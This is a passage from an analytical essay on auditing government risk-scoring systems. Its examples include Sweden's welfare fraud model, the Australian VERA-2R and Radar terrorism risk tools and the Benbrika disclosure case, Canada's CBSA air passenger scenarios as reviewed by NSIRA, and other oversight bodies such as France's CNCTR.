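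When an agency stops using a model, an official inquiry can also end before it reaches a conclusion. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened a case on the Social Insurance Agency, citing the Lighthouse Reports article (IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier. It told a reporter that it wanted to check whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In November IMY closed the case without investigating further, because the processing it had meant to examine had ended (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)). The journalists' work probably helped to end the practice, but people whom the model had wrongly flagged since 2013 got no ruling on whether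 its use was lawful.

An agency that knows an audit is coming could run a cleaner version of the score on the auditor's test cases, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. If it knows that the auditor will compare men and women, it could also adjust the score until it flags both at equal rates, and leave the treatment of single mothers or people with poor Dutch unchanged.

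Records from ordinary operations are harder for an agency to arrange in advance, particularly if they are older than the request. The Swedish data came from investigations that had finished years before the journalists asked for the data. Testing every indicator, as the journalists did with all 315 in Rotterdam, leaves an agency less room to fix only the comparisons it expects. But an outsider who depends on the agency for the model file cannot be sure that the agency used that model.

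## Whether a score predicts anything when the event is rare

The journalists who audited Sweden's parental benefit score could check it against 1,047 randomly chosen claims because enough of those claims contained mistakes. A random sample of 1,047 air travellers would almost certainly contain no terrorist. A score that predicts such a rare event is hard to test, and most of its flags will be wrong even if the score is good.

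### Forty real cases in ten thousand flags

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 50 are real cases. Its score flags 80 percent of the real cases, or 40 people, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only 40 of the roughly 10,040 flags, or 0.4 percent, are right.

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases that the score flags, and *w* the share of other people that it wrongly flags, then

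share of flags that are right = *sb* ÷ [*sb* + *w*(1 − *b*)].

When *b* is very small, this is roughly *b* × (*s* ÷ *w*). Here *s* ÷ *w* is 80, so a flagged person is about 80 times as likely to be a real case as someone picked at random. That is the argument for using the score for triage. If officials check everyone it flags, they find 40 of the 50 real cases, while the same number of random checks would find an average of 0.5.

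Officials check 250 innocent people for each real case they find. That may be acceptable if a check means a few extra questions, but it clearly isn't if a check means detention. For half of its flags to be right, the agency would have to cut wrong flags from 1 in 100 innocent people to 1 in 25,000.

The result is very different if the agency starts with a smaller group. Suppose the police first narrow the million people to 1,000 suspects who include all 50 real cases. The same score now flags 40 real cases and about 10 other people, so about four in five flags are correct. An auditor can learn very little from a claim that a score is "80 percent accurate" without knowing whom the agency screened.

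The agency may not know the 80 percent figure either, because it rarely learns about the people its score missed. Even if it eventually found all 50 real cases, chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

### What "no better than chance" means

The usual measure of predictive validity is the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of real cases flagged against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen person who is not a case, with a tie counting as half.

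For example, suppose two extremists get ratings of "high" and "moderate", and three other people get "high", "moderate" and "low". Of the six possible pairs of one extremist and one other person, the extremist has the higher rating in three, the same rating in two and the lower rating in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3 + 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what an official would get by assigning ratings at random. *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, Corner and Taylor's report for the Australian government, treats values above 0.75 as good and values between 0.5 and 0.6 as worthless. AUC can be low even when nearly all the predictions are right. An official who rated all of the million people "low" would be right about 99.995 percent of them and still have an AUC of 0.5.

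The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so researchers can use it to compare tests on different groups. For the same reason, it doesn't measure what share of flags are right. The imaginary score that catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest has a very good AUC, about 0.9, but 99.6 percent of its flags are wrong.

### The Australian tests

VERA-2R is a form that Australian experts use to assess terrorist offenders. It covers 34 factors, such as a commitment to an ideology that justifies violence, and 11 background indicators, such as criminal history. The assessor rates most of them as low, moderate or high and then gives an overall rating, without adding up points. *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (Belton and Cherney, 2024) lists all the factors and indicators. Radar is a separate Australian government tool for screening people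 for signs of radicalisation and then examining some of them in depth.

In 2018 Australia's Department of Home Affairs commissioned Emily Corner and Helen Taylor, of the Australian National University, to test both tools. They reviewed 306 studies and submitted their report in May 2020. The studies contained 1,532 variables with a statistical link to radicalisation or terrorism, of which VERA-2R covered 14.2 percent and Radar 5.9 percent.

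Those percentages are less damning than they look, because nobody could use a form with 1,532 questions and a few good indicators might be enough. The review's other findings are more worrying. Only about half of the cited statements in VERA-2R's documentation matched the works they cited. In Radar's documentation, 30.5 percent of the statements supporting its factors rested only on its writers' opinion. The only themes that Corner and Taylor found consistently across the literature were social networks, being male and being young, and the last two describe too many people to help much in singling anyone out.

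For the experiment, the researchers wrote 60 short case descriptions of violent extremists, non-violent extremists and people who were neither, drawing some from confidential files. They tried to recruit 67 assessors, but only 30 took part, partly because of extreme weather. Ten were students, nine were counter-terrorism experts without training in the tools, and eleven had been trained in them. Each used one of the two tools, and nearly all rated four cases in a session of up to three and a half hours.

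The AUC values, with the range that the data leave plausible in brackets, were:

| What the rating had to pick out | VERA-2R | Radar, in-depth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Violent extremism | 0.60 (0.46–0.75) | 0.64 (0.50–0.79) |
| Radicalisation | 0.70 (0.55–0.85) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) |
| Violence | 0.51 (0.36–0.66) | 0.55 (0.40–0.69) |

VERA-2R performed poorly at its intended task, assessing the risk of violent extremism. Radar performed well at its own task, identifying radicalised people, but poorly at the other two tasks. Corner and Taylor doubted that Radar's good result came from the tool itself. Assessors often relied on their own knowledge instead, and Radar's documentation defines the risk in seven ways, so more kinds of people counted as correct hits.

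In the experiment, Radar did better than chance for radicalisation. The result for VERA-2R was uncertain, since its range for violent extremism includes both pure chance and fairly useful accuracy. Journalists nevertheless reported that the researchers had found both tools no better than flipping a coin. The phrase about chance comes from another part of the report, where Corner and Taylor concluded from the literature, not the experiment, that tools with so little evidence behind them could not be expected to beat chance.

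The base rate also affects how often a "high" rating on VERA-2R is right. Among the cases that assessors rated "high", 64 percent were violent extremists, compared with 28.8 percent of the whole sample, so the rating multiplied the odds by about 4.4. If only five in 100 real offenders were going to commit an extremist attack, the same rating would be right about 19 percent of the time. This figure is rough, because the researchers warn that such calculations work poorly with a three-level rating.

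Assessors also disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. VERA-2R's average was 0.24, and Radar's two stages averaged 0.47 and 0.35. Training made no measurable difference to accuracy, but with three groups of about ten people, the researchers could easily have missed one. They also compared pairs of Radar cases that differed only in ideology, and the ratings differed in two pairs. In one, the Islamist version got a higher rating than the Christian fundamentalist version. Because assessors disagreed so often, two pairs are not much evidence of bias.

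Corner and Taylor called their findings preliminary and expected different results in real use, where assessors have more time. Assessors complained that the case descriptions were short, though the trained ones said real files often contain even less.

Belton and Cherney, by contrast, agreed well when they separately rated 50 Australian extremists on VERA-2R. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.83, on another scale that runs up to 1. But they were colleagues who had taken the same three-day course, and they chose the best-documented cases, with an average of 29 sources each. They still found low predictive validity, even though their test should have been easy. They counted people as violent if there was clear evidence of plans for an attack, and planning an attack is one of VERA-2R's indicators.

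### The Benbrika case

In 2008 a jury convicted Abdul Nacer Benbrika of terrorism offences connected with leading a terrorist organisation, and his sentence was due to end in November 2020. Under Division 105A of Australia's Criminal Code, a court can order such a person to be kept in prison for up to three more years, and can renew the order. The court must be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that the person poses an unacceptable risk of committing a serious terrorism offence. The government must disclose anything it has that counts against an order.

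On 24 December 2020 Justice Andrew Tinney ordered that Benbrika be detained for three more years. He rejected the argument by Benbrika's lawyers that VERA-2R was not appropriate for predicting reoffending, according to *In a Corner* (Theodora, 2024), a column in the legal magazine Justinian. Neither Tinney nor the lawyers knew that the department had held a report on this question since May.

The report came to light by accident when Grant Donaldson, then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), saw it mentioned on Corner's webpage while reviewing Division 105A. Donaldson, whose job was to review Australia's security laws, used his legal powers to get the report from the department. *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code* (Naylor, 2024) dates the handover to around September 2022. The department publicly confirmed in November that the report existed,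 and Benbrika applied for a review of his detention the next month.

The department had attached a note to Donaldson's copy saying that it contained operationally sensitive material. That may have been true of the passages on individual Radar indicators. When the department later released the report under the freedom of information law, it blacked out those passages and the lists of factors assessors found most useful, but left in the AUC values. It could have given Benbrika's lawyers the same version in 2020. Knowing that the tool has an AUC of 0.6 does not help anyone lower their rating, so the argument that publication helps people evade a score does not apply to test results.

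In December 2023, Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth of the Supreme Court of Victoria replaced the detention order with supervision in the community. In her reasons, given in June 2024 as *Benbrika v Attorney-General* [2024] VSC 265, she held that the government had clearly broken its duty to disclose and called the failure a "serious interference with the administration of justice". *Peter Dutton referred to national security watchdog*, by Woods and Giannini, reports that the department had also withheld four other expert reports that were critical.

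The government blamed error and oversight. Naylor reports that Hollingworth rejected the department's explanation as "utterly disingenuous". No official with personal knowledge of the decisions had given evidence, and in one message, somebody asked the researchers to make the report more favourable to the department.

Discrediting the tool helped to get Benbrika out of prison, but Hollingworth still found that he posed an unacceptable risk of radicalising others. The government's own expert had rated his risk as moderate to low, and Benbrika's expert had called it minuscule. Hollingworth made the supervision order for one year instead of the three years requested, partly so that the government would not benefit from having withheld the reports.

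Other people may have lost more. Naylor points out that the failure affected every Division 105A case since May 2020. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties says the department also kept the report from the state government and the federal parliamentary committee that examined the scheme in 2021. That committee recommended an independent review of VERA-2R and similar tools, apparently without knowing that the department already had one.

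### The department's defence

In May 2023 a department spokesperson told AAP that the department still supported both tools. The spokesperson cited a second report, from the government's Australian Institute of Criminology, which had found VERA-2R the "most suitable" tool for post-sentence orders. The New Daily's story also quoted talking points for ministers. If asked why the Corner report had stayed secret, the minister was to say that the department had considered its duty to disclose the report and had not disclosed it.

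The second report, *Review of violent extremism risk assessment tools in Division 104 control orders* (Cubitt and Wolbers, 2022), is a weak defence. Cubitt and Wolbers reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, but testing the tools was outside their brief. They recommended keeping VERA-2R on condition that independent researchers validate it. They considered Radar unsuitable for control orders, so the department could not use the report to defend Radar there, although the tool may have other uses. They also wanted experts to state clearly that the tools do not by themselves predict violent extremism, and the agencies that fund such research to publish all of it.

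Hollingworth had asked the INSLM to look into the withheld reports. Donaldson's successor, Jake Blight, replied in the INSLM's *Statement* that his job was to review laws, not the conduct of individuals. Two government departments, including Home Affairs itself, then agreed to set up a preliminary inquiry, and in July 2024 they chose a former judge, Alan Robertson, to run it. *FOI25/090*, an entry in the Attorney-General's Department's log of information requests, records a request for Robertson's findings and the briefings based on them. The department released one document in full and four in part.

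The disclosure problem came back in 2025, when the government again sought an order against Benbrika. According to 11 St James Hall's *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2) [2025] VSC 223* (2025), a summary by a barristers' chambers, the government disclosed an intelligence report and a case note only just before and during the trial, though both undermined the evidence of its own psychiatric expert. Under the government's procedure, two people reviewed each document, but nobody had to make a third check if they disagreed, so a single lawyer could end up deciding. The judge said this raised "serious questions".

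In the same litigation, the judge let the government withhold other information from Benbrika on national security grounds and let only his lawyers see some material that would help him, according to 11 St James Hall's *Attorney-General of the Commonwealth v Nacer Benbrika [2025] VSC 83* (2025). The government's record in this case is a reason for auditors to ask for every evaluation of a tool that an agency has commissioned, with the dates.

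### The German and English tools

RADAR-iTE, the German police's form for suspected Islamist extremists, is unrelated to the Australian Radar despite the similar name. Nobody can calculate an AUC from the published figures, because they do not show what the people rated "high" and "moderate" went on to do.

The base rate gives some idea of how often a "high" rating could be right. Suppose that ten of the 497 people the police had rated by August 2019 would have attempted an attack, and that all ten were among the 186 rated high risk. Only about 5 percent of the high ratings would be right, even though the instrument had missed nobody. The case reviews that are supposed to catch the false positives therefore matter more than the score, and an auditor would need their results as well as the spreadsheet.

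Germany keeps the indicators in RADAR-iTE secret, while Australian experts still use VERA-2R even though its indicators are public. This weakens the German argument for secrecy but doesn't settle it, because RADAR-iTE adds up points by a fixed rule, and someone who knew the indicators could work out roughly what to hide. An expert using VERA-2R decides how much each indicator matters, which makes the result harder to manipulate but also harder to check.

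Cubitt and Wolbers compared four tools and judged the English one, ERG 22+, and VERA-2R the most suitable for Australian court orders. By "suitable" they meant that a tool fitted the purpose and the available evidence, not that anyone had shown it could predict attacks. They warned that there was too little research on any of the four and called for urgent independent validation studies.

### Tools that guide judgment

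The people who designed VERA-2R and Radar say that these tools structure an expert's judgment and do not predict, and that measuring their predictive validity is not feasible. An expert who works through a list is less likely to forget something important or be swayed by one shocking fact, and two experts who use the same list can compare their reasons. Everyone Cubitt and Wolbers interviewed preferred this approach to both unaided judgment and a mechanical score.

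The reply is convincing where the aim is to manage someone. A list of topics is useful to a prison deciding which offender needs help finding work and which needs to be kept away from an old friend, even if the list cannot rank people by risk. Corner and Taylor agree that a tool with poor predictive validity can still help with planning, though they did not test that use.

When the government asks a court to keep someone in prison, the court has to decide whether the person poses an unacceptable risk in the future. An expert who answers "moderate" or "high" is making a prediction, whatever the form is called. If the expert relied mostly on clinical experience, the court needs evidence about how often such experts are right, and the tool should not make the opinion look more scientific than it is. Donaldson went further, questioning whether anyone could ever validate such predictions and recommending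 that continuing detention be abolished.

Corner and Taylor reply to the claim about feasibility that researchers routinely test tools for predicting general violence, but general violence is much more common than terrorism. Suppose that researchers follow 100 released terrorist offenders, that five reoffend, and that the tool has a true AUC of 0.75, which is good. By the standard approximation, the plausible range for the AUC would run from about 0.50 to 1.00, so the researchers could barely distinguish a good tool from a useless one. Pooling cases from several countries would help, though the countries' laws and extremist movements differ.

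The narrower claim that the tools improve judgment would be easier to test. Researchers could give the same files to two groups of experts, one with a tool and one without, and compare how well each group separated the known attackers from the others and how often its members agreed. Corner and Taylor gave every assessor one of the two tools, so their experiment cannot test this claim. An agency could run the comparison on its closed files with cleared staff and publish each group's AUC without naming any indicators.

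## Audits by inspectors with security clearance

Grant Donaldson obtained the suppressed Australian report because the law let him demand documents from the department. Several countries have standing oversight bodies with similar powers. Their inspectors hold security clearances, read the secret criteria and the case files, and publish their findings after officials remove anything they consider harmful.

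Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is one of these bodies. It has up to seven members and a secretariat with expertise in law, technology and national security. By law, NSIRA may see all information held by federal departments except Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. It sends a classified report to the responsible minister and later publishes an edited version. Its recommendations are not binding.

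### How Canada selects air passengers

Airlines send the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) data about everyone on a commercial flight to Canada. The data include passport details, such as nationality, sex and date of birth, and booking details, such as the itinerary and method of payment. In 2019–20 CBSA received data on 33.9 million travellers. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* describes two ways the agency decides whom to look at more closely.

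In the manual method, an officer picks a flight that seems risky and then picks passengers from its list. In the automated method, software compares every passenger with a set of "scenarios", each a combination of indicators that CBSA associates with a particular offence. The software selects anyone who matches all the indicators in at least one scenario. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that CBSA used to give each traveller an individual score but switched to scenarios to align its system with the American one. Scenarios have no points or cut-off. In the example of the invented score, a scenario might select everyone who has both A and C.

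An officer then checks government databases and sometimes social media. For possible national security risks, the officer must also ask the US border authorities about the person. If the officer cannot rule out the risk, they issue a "target", an instruction for airport staff to take the passenger aside for questions. Staff may then search the passenger's luggage or phone. In 2019–20, officers issued targets for 15 percent of the people they assessed.

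### What the reviewers obtained

NSIRA looked at the programme as it ran between November 2020 and September 2021. The reviewers read the templates of all scenarios active on 26 May 2021 and asked for the supporting documents for 12 of them. They also examined 83 targets from early 2021, 59 from the manual method and 24 from scenarios. CBSA gave them legal opinions and figures on past results, and demonstrated the system live at its targeting centre.

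The reviewers first checked whether CBSA was using the data for permitted purposes. All the scenarios complied with the Customs Act. But a stricter regulation allows CBSA to use booking data only to find people involved in terrorism or serious transnational crime. To count as serious, a crime must, among other things, be punishable by at least four years in prison. In at least 28 scenarios, the reviewers could not see why the suspected offence was serious enough. At least 20 scenarios listed three or more grounds for refusing entry without explaining why all of them were relevant.

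The manual method was harder to check because officers did not consistently record why they had picked a passenger. The reviewers had to infer the reasons from the 59 targets, and they could clearly tell that the officer suspected a qualifying offence in only 29 of them. If the 59 were a random sample, the true share could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower. Targets also exclude passengers whom officers picked and then cleared, so the reviewers learned nothing about why officers had picked them.

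### Seven tests of a scenario

Some scenarios use nationality, age or sex as indicators, or features closely related to them. Canadian law allows CBSA to treat passengers worse on these grounds only if it can justify doing so. The reviewers therefore asked seven questions about the 12 scenarios:

1. Is the supporting information objective and empirical?
2. Are its sources credible and reliable?
3. Is it up to date?
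4. Does it connect the indicators to the suspected offence?
5. Do the indicators point to this offence in particular?
6. Does the pattern come from a representative number of people?
7. Has the scenario found offences in the past?

CBSA had an adequate justification for one scenario out of 12. The reviewers found these problems:

| Problem | Scenarios affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The documents did not mention at least one of the indicators | 11 |
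| Nobody could tell whether the pattern came from a representative number of people | 11 |
| The documents said too little about how likely or how harmful the offence was | 11 |
| CBSA could not find at least one document that it had cited | 9 |
| The information was more than five years old | 4 |
| Nothing showed that the indicators had ever been associated with a confirmed offence | 4 |
| The scenario had led to no enforcement action or useful intelligence in the two years examined | 3 |

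The documents supporting one scenario included a speculative newspaper opinion piece. The scenario that passed was based on a clear pattern in a large number of confirmed offences, so the tests could be met.

The sixth test matters because a scenario based on a few cases can lead to seizures that seem to confirm it. Suppose officers catch three young women from one city carrying drugs and write a scenario that describes them. They then search more young women from that city and find drugs on 2 percent of them. If officers would also find drugs on 2 percent of passengers chosen at random, the scenario is no better than chance.

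CBSA could not make this comparison because it did not track the results of random examinations. On average, a quarter of its targets led to what it called a "resultant" examination, but the rate ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 percent across the sampled scenarios. In many scenarios, fewer than 5 percent of the passengers who matched had such a result. A resultant examination may produce useful intelligence without confirming an offence. Many of the results also concerned a different problem from the one the scenario was meant to detect.

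### What 12 scenarios can support

If the reviewers chose the 12 scenarios at random, finding 11 without an adequate justification means that at least about 62 percent of all active scenarios probably had the same problem, at the 95 percent confidence level. A random sample of 12 is large enough to show that the problem was widespread, but too small to show whether national security scenarios were worse than those for drugs or migration. If the reviewers deliberately chose scenarios that looked weak, the result is weak evidence about the others.

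A scenario may work even without an adequate justification, since CBSA might have lost the documents supporting it. NSIRA therefore concluded that there was a risk of discrimination and said it would need more data to establish whether CBSA had discriminated. But Canadian law requires the agency to justify the unequal treatment, so missing documents are a legal problem for CBSA even if its officers' hunches were correct.

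When the reviewers looked at all the active national security scenarios, rather than only the sample, they found that the scenarios concentrated on one profile of passenger. Suppose that ten scenarios each combine the same profile, men under 35 from one country, with a different itinerary, and that each itinerary fits one in 50 of those men. Each scenario looks narrow, but together they could select one in five of the men. An auditor who sees only a few scenarios could miss this, and it was not clear that CBSA regularly assessed the combined effect itself.

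### What the public could not read

The published review replaces each deleted passage with a short note on what it contained. Readers learn that the national security scenarios focused on "a certain profile of passengers", but not which profile. The deleted details also include the number of active scenarios, the number of passengers targeted each year, and how many scenarios relied on age, sex or national origin.

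Keeping the profile secret has some justification, because a terrorist group that knew the profile could send people who do not fit it. But secrecy also prevents people who do fit it from knowing that they have grounds to complain. The case for hiding the totals is much weaker. Nobody can evade a scenario by learning how many there are, and the Privacy Commissioner had published similar totals for national security scenarios in 2017.

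### The 2017 audit and CBSA's promises

In the year to January 2017, CBSA ran 188 national security scenarios. The scenarios matched about 60,000 of some 29 million travellers, and officers issued targets for 552 of those matched. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined 90 of the target files. The files contained tax records of people who merely lived at the same address, printouts of relatives' social media pages and, in one case, notes on a person's post-traumatic stress disorder and medication.

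CBSA described 50.9 percent of its national security targets as successful, which would be about 281 people, or roughly one in 210 of those who matched a scenario. Even this overstates the success, because the agency counted immigration problems, contraband and intermediate steps such as further investigation. The other 209 in every 210 may not have noticed anything, but American border officials had received their details.

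The commissioner's office also found that CBSA had launched scenarios without the formal privacy and human rights reviews it had promised in 2016. CBSA then agreed to carry out these reviews before launching any national security scenario, and to include national security outcomes in its measures of success. It had already stopped copying tax information into its files in May 2017.

NSIRA's review of a period about four years later covers the other promises. CBSA reviewed scenarios for human rights problems when it activated them, but NSIRA could not tell whether the people doing this understood what counts as discrimination. The officers who chose passengers had received no specific human rights training. "Resultant" still did not always mean a confirmed offence.

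CBSA agreed to all five of NSIRA's recommendations, according to the government responses NSIRA published. It promised to record the information that justifies each indicator and to review every scenario annually. It also said it was "satisfied" that justifications existed and accepted only that its documentation could be better. NSIRA had asked for a comparison group so that CBSA could measure its scenarios against a baseline. In response, CBSA described general work on data about different groups but did not mention a comparison group or give a date.

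NSIRA appears not to have published a follow-up on passenger targeting, though its *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025) says it began dedicated reviews in 2024 of how departments carry out past recommendations. Meanwhile, CBSA has gone back to scoring individuals at the land border. CIC News' *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (2025) reports that a tool called the Travel Compliance Indicator gives people a "compliance score" at six crossings that the government has not named. CBSA plans to use it at all land crossings by late 2027 and later at airports and seaports. NSIRA can review only national security and intelligence activities, so its power to audit this score may depend on how CBSA uses it. The privacy commissioner's office is not limited to those activities.

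### Oversight bodies in other countries

| Body | What it may see | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| NSIRA, Canada | Everything federal departments hold except Cabinet confidences | No |
| CNCTR, France | The intelligence services' detection algorithms, their parameters and their results | It can object, and a court then decides |
| TIB, Netherlands | Requests by the intelligence services to use intrusive powers | Yes, by refusing permission |
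| CTIVD, Netherlands | The files of the two intelligence services | Only in certain cases |
| Court of Audit, Netherlands | Records of ministries and other public bodies | No |
| ICIBI, United Kingdom | Home Office files on borders and immigration | No |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner, United Kingdom | Surveillance warrants and records of how agencies use them | Yes, by refusing to approve a warrant |
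| PCLOB, United States | Federal agencies' records on counter-terrorism | No |

The French commission CNCTR has the most direct role in approving secret criteria. French intelligence services run algorithms on connection data, the records of who communicated with whom and when, to look for signs of a terrorist threat. Under article L. 851-3 of the internal security code, CNCTR gives the prime minister an opinion on each algorithm and its detection parameters. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the service must report how many identifiers the algorithm flagged and how relevant the flags were. If the prime minister overrules CNCTR, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has 24 hours to decide. The service must wait for its ruling except in an emergency.

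The intelligence services have no direct access to the data that the algorithms search. According to a text on the Assemblée nationale website, the government dropped a plan to put probes on telecoms networks and instead sends the data to an office under the prime minister. CNCTR calls this arrangement an essential safeguard. The arrangement also helps an auditor because the office that runs the algorithm is separate from the service that wants the flags.

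The inspectors' workload is growing. The government may now use the algorithms, on a trial basis, to detect foreign interference as well, according to Theatrum Belli, a French defence website. CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) notes that data collection from people's computers has more than doubled in five years. *Amendement N°CL25*, an amendment to a defence bill by Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, proposed sending parliament's intelligence delegation reports that include examples of the algorithms in use. The explanatory note mentions giving the delegation a copy of the algorithms, but the wording that the deputies adopted covers only the examples.

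In the Netherlands, the TIB approves the most intrusive powers in advance, and the CTIVD inspects the intelligence services afterwards. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 lets the CTIVD stop some operations against countries that run hacking campaigns, though the minister can appeal. Neither body supervises the algorithms of ordinary ministries. The Court of Audit does examine these, and in 2022 it reported that six of the nine government algorithms it had tested fell short of its basic requirements, including one the police use to predict where crime will occur. It can only publish such findings and leave parliament to act on them.

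Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has strong powers over surveillance, including the power to refuse warrants, but a marriage triage tool that relies on registrars' reports does not need a surveillance warrant. The borders inspector, ICIBI, can examine such a tool but depends on the Home Secretary, who publishes the inspector's reports and may remove material on national security grounds. In February 2024 the Home Secretary dismissed the inspector, David Neal, who had given newspapers information about unchecked private flights. The post stayed empty until June.

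The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can examine counter-terrorism programmes across the government. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. The board kept its legal right to see secret files, but it had only one member left and needed three for a quorum to make decisions.

### Missing records

NSIRA had a right to almost every document, but it could not review documents that nobody had written or kept. The problem goes beyond CBSA. Global News' *CSIS can break the law. They need to document it better* (2026) reports a 2026 NSIRA finding that CSIS, Canada's intelligence service, had not properly documented its justifications for otherwise illegal activities.

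NSIRA recommended that CBSA record its reasons for selecting passengers and justify each indicator. CBSA could enforce this with software that keeps a scenario inactive until the file contains a source for every indicator, and switches the scenario off when a source becomes too old.

CBSA told the privacy commissioner's office that it kept no active record of travellers who matched a scenario but whom officers then cleared. This helps protect those travellers from lasting suspicion, but it prevents anyone from counting how many people in each group were wrongly flagged. The agency could make that count possible by keeping totals for each scenario by nationality, sex and age group, without names.

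### Mandates that leave out effectiveness

An audit of Canada's no-fly list found serious faults but did not ask whether the list is useful. NSIRA's *Review of the Passenger Protect Program and Secure Air Travel Act*, published in February 2026, found that everyone had met the legal criteria when the government first listed them. But the government had kept some people on the list without lawful justification, and had six times missed the 90-day deadline for reviewing the list. According to the radio station CKOM, the latest brief on one person clearly showed that they no longer met the legal threshold.

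The review did not cover whether the list is necessary or effective, or how officials choose whom to nominate. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition, pointed this out in a statement that the privacy group FIPA republished. The coalition said nobody had ever independently studied whether the list works, and called for a wider inquiry.

NSIRA describes effectiveness as the responsibility of NSICOP, a separate committee of parliamentarians. But NSIRA's own mandate covers necessity, and it is difficult to judge whether a measure is necessary without knowing whether it works. NSIRA did examine results in the passenger review, because an indicator that does not predict an offence can hardly justify treating one nationality worse than others. Inspectors with a purely legal mandate can use the same reasoning. The French renewal rule goes further by requiring the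 intelligence service to produce figures on its flags each time it seeks renewal.

### Too few technical staff

NSIRA lists documents, briefings, a demonstration and figures supplied by CBSA as the sources for its passenger review, but no test in which the reviewers ran the scenarios themselves. NSIRA said that CBSA did not gather data on how its targeting affected different groups, but the passenger records already contain nationality, sex and date of birth. A cleared analyst could run every active scenario on a month of stored records and count the matches for each nationality.

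At the 2016–17 rate, a month of records would cover about 2.4 million passengers and produce about 5,000 national security matches. A nationality that made up 1 percent of passengers would have 24,000 people in the data, enough to detect a match rate twice the average. The test would be incomplete because the records do not contain ethnicity or religion, but it would measure a gap in match rates rather than only identify a "risk" of discrimination. NSIRA would then need outcomes for each group to judge whether CBSA could justify the gap.

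Oversight bodies need staff who can run such tests, but few statisticians have the necessary clearance. One remedy is to lend specialists to several bodies in turn. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a standing panel of technical advisers. NSIRA's *Departmental Results Report* for 2024–25 says that its secretariat significantly increased its capacity and expertise.

### Advice that the agency may ignore

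In 2020 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that the airport security agency, TSA, had not followed its own rules for Quiet Skies or shown that the programme made flying safer. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that TSA accepted some of the recommendations but rejected this conclusion. The head of TSA, David Pekoske, replied that 58 of the travellers it had monitored since 2014 had later gone on the terrorist watchlist. He said this made Quiet Skies selectees about 30 times as likely as a random passenger to be a high risk.

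Pekoske's figure does not resolve the inspector general's criticism, because high-risk passengers are rare. If one random passenger in 300,000 were a high risk, 30 times that rate would still be only one in 10,000. Monitoring people may also have helped to put them on the watchlist, in which case the figure partly reflects the monitoring itself. The programme continued until 2025.

The obvious remedy is to give the inspector a veto, as the Dutch TIB has. But inspectors who approve a system share responsibility for it and may find it harder to criticise later. France reduces this problem by leaving the final decision to a court. Permission that expires unless the agency shows results would also have put the burden of proof on TSA. NSIRA has no veto and relies on publicity. It is considering ways to tell the public more quickly when departments obstruct it.

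### Closeness to the agency

Inspectors learn how a secret system works mainly from the people who run it. Over months they may come to share those people's assumptions, or avoid conclusions that would make the next inspection harder. Readers cannot easily tell from the reports whether this has happened, because an inspector who has become too sympathetic would write much the same report as one who correctly found nothing wrong.

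Inspectors' formal ties to government are easier to see. The American inspector general works inside the department he audits, the British inspector can lose his job if he displeases the minister, and the members of SyRI's steering group came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. Fixed terms, appointment by parliament and having more than one auditor would reduce this dependence. In Canada, the privacy commissioner's office and NSIRA examined the same programme from different angles, and the second audit found that CBSA had not fully kept its promises after the first.

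NSIRA's relations with the departments seem strained. In its annual report, it complains of resistance to its access rights, inconsistent disclosure, and excessive demands for redactions in every file it handles under the access-to-information law. The government has also neglected the oversight system. In 2026 it missed the deadline for reviewing Bill C-59, the law that introduced this kind of civilian oversight, according to Global News' *Liberals blow past deadline to review major national security law* (2026).

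### Redacted findings that readers must trust

By the time of its annual report, NSIRA had published five of the nine reviews it completed in 2024. The other four were still being redacted. Even readers of a published review have to trust NSIRA a good deal, because they cannot look at the 12 scenarios and decide whether NSIRA judged them fairly.

Outsiders have to take less on trust when inspectors publish their method and counts. NSIRA set out its seven tests and said how many scenarios failed on each point, so readers can disagree with the standard or object that 12 is a small sample. It could go further by asking an independent judge to settle disputes over redactions and by letting cleared members of parliament read the full version. At present, the best confirmation of NSIRA's findings available to outsiders is partial and comes from CBSA, which had seen the classified findings and had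 strong reason to dispute them. CBSA insisted that justifications existed but acknowledged that better documentation could help others verify them.

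## Inspection rights at Europe's borders: ETIAS and the AI Act

NSIRA's reviewers read Canada's passenger scenarios only after officers had been using them for some time. The European Union could check its own version sooner, because ETIAS, its travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, has not started yet. ETIAS will screen applicants with secret rules much like the Canadian scenarios. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, includes rights to inspect secret systems, but it has exemptions and long transition periods, so these rights may not apply to ETIAS for years.

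### How ETIAS screens an application

Applicants, who will include Americans and Britons, will fill in an online form and pay €20. The ETIAS Regulation of 2018 sets out what happens next:

1. The central computer system compares the form with European and Interpol databases, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime, and with the screening rules.
2. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically.
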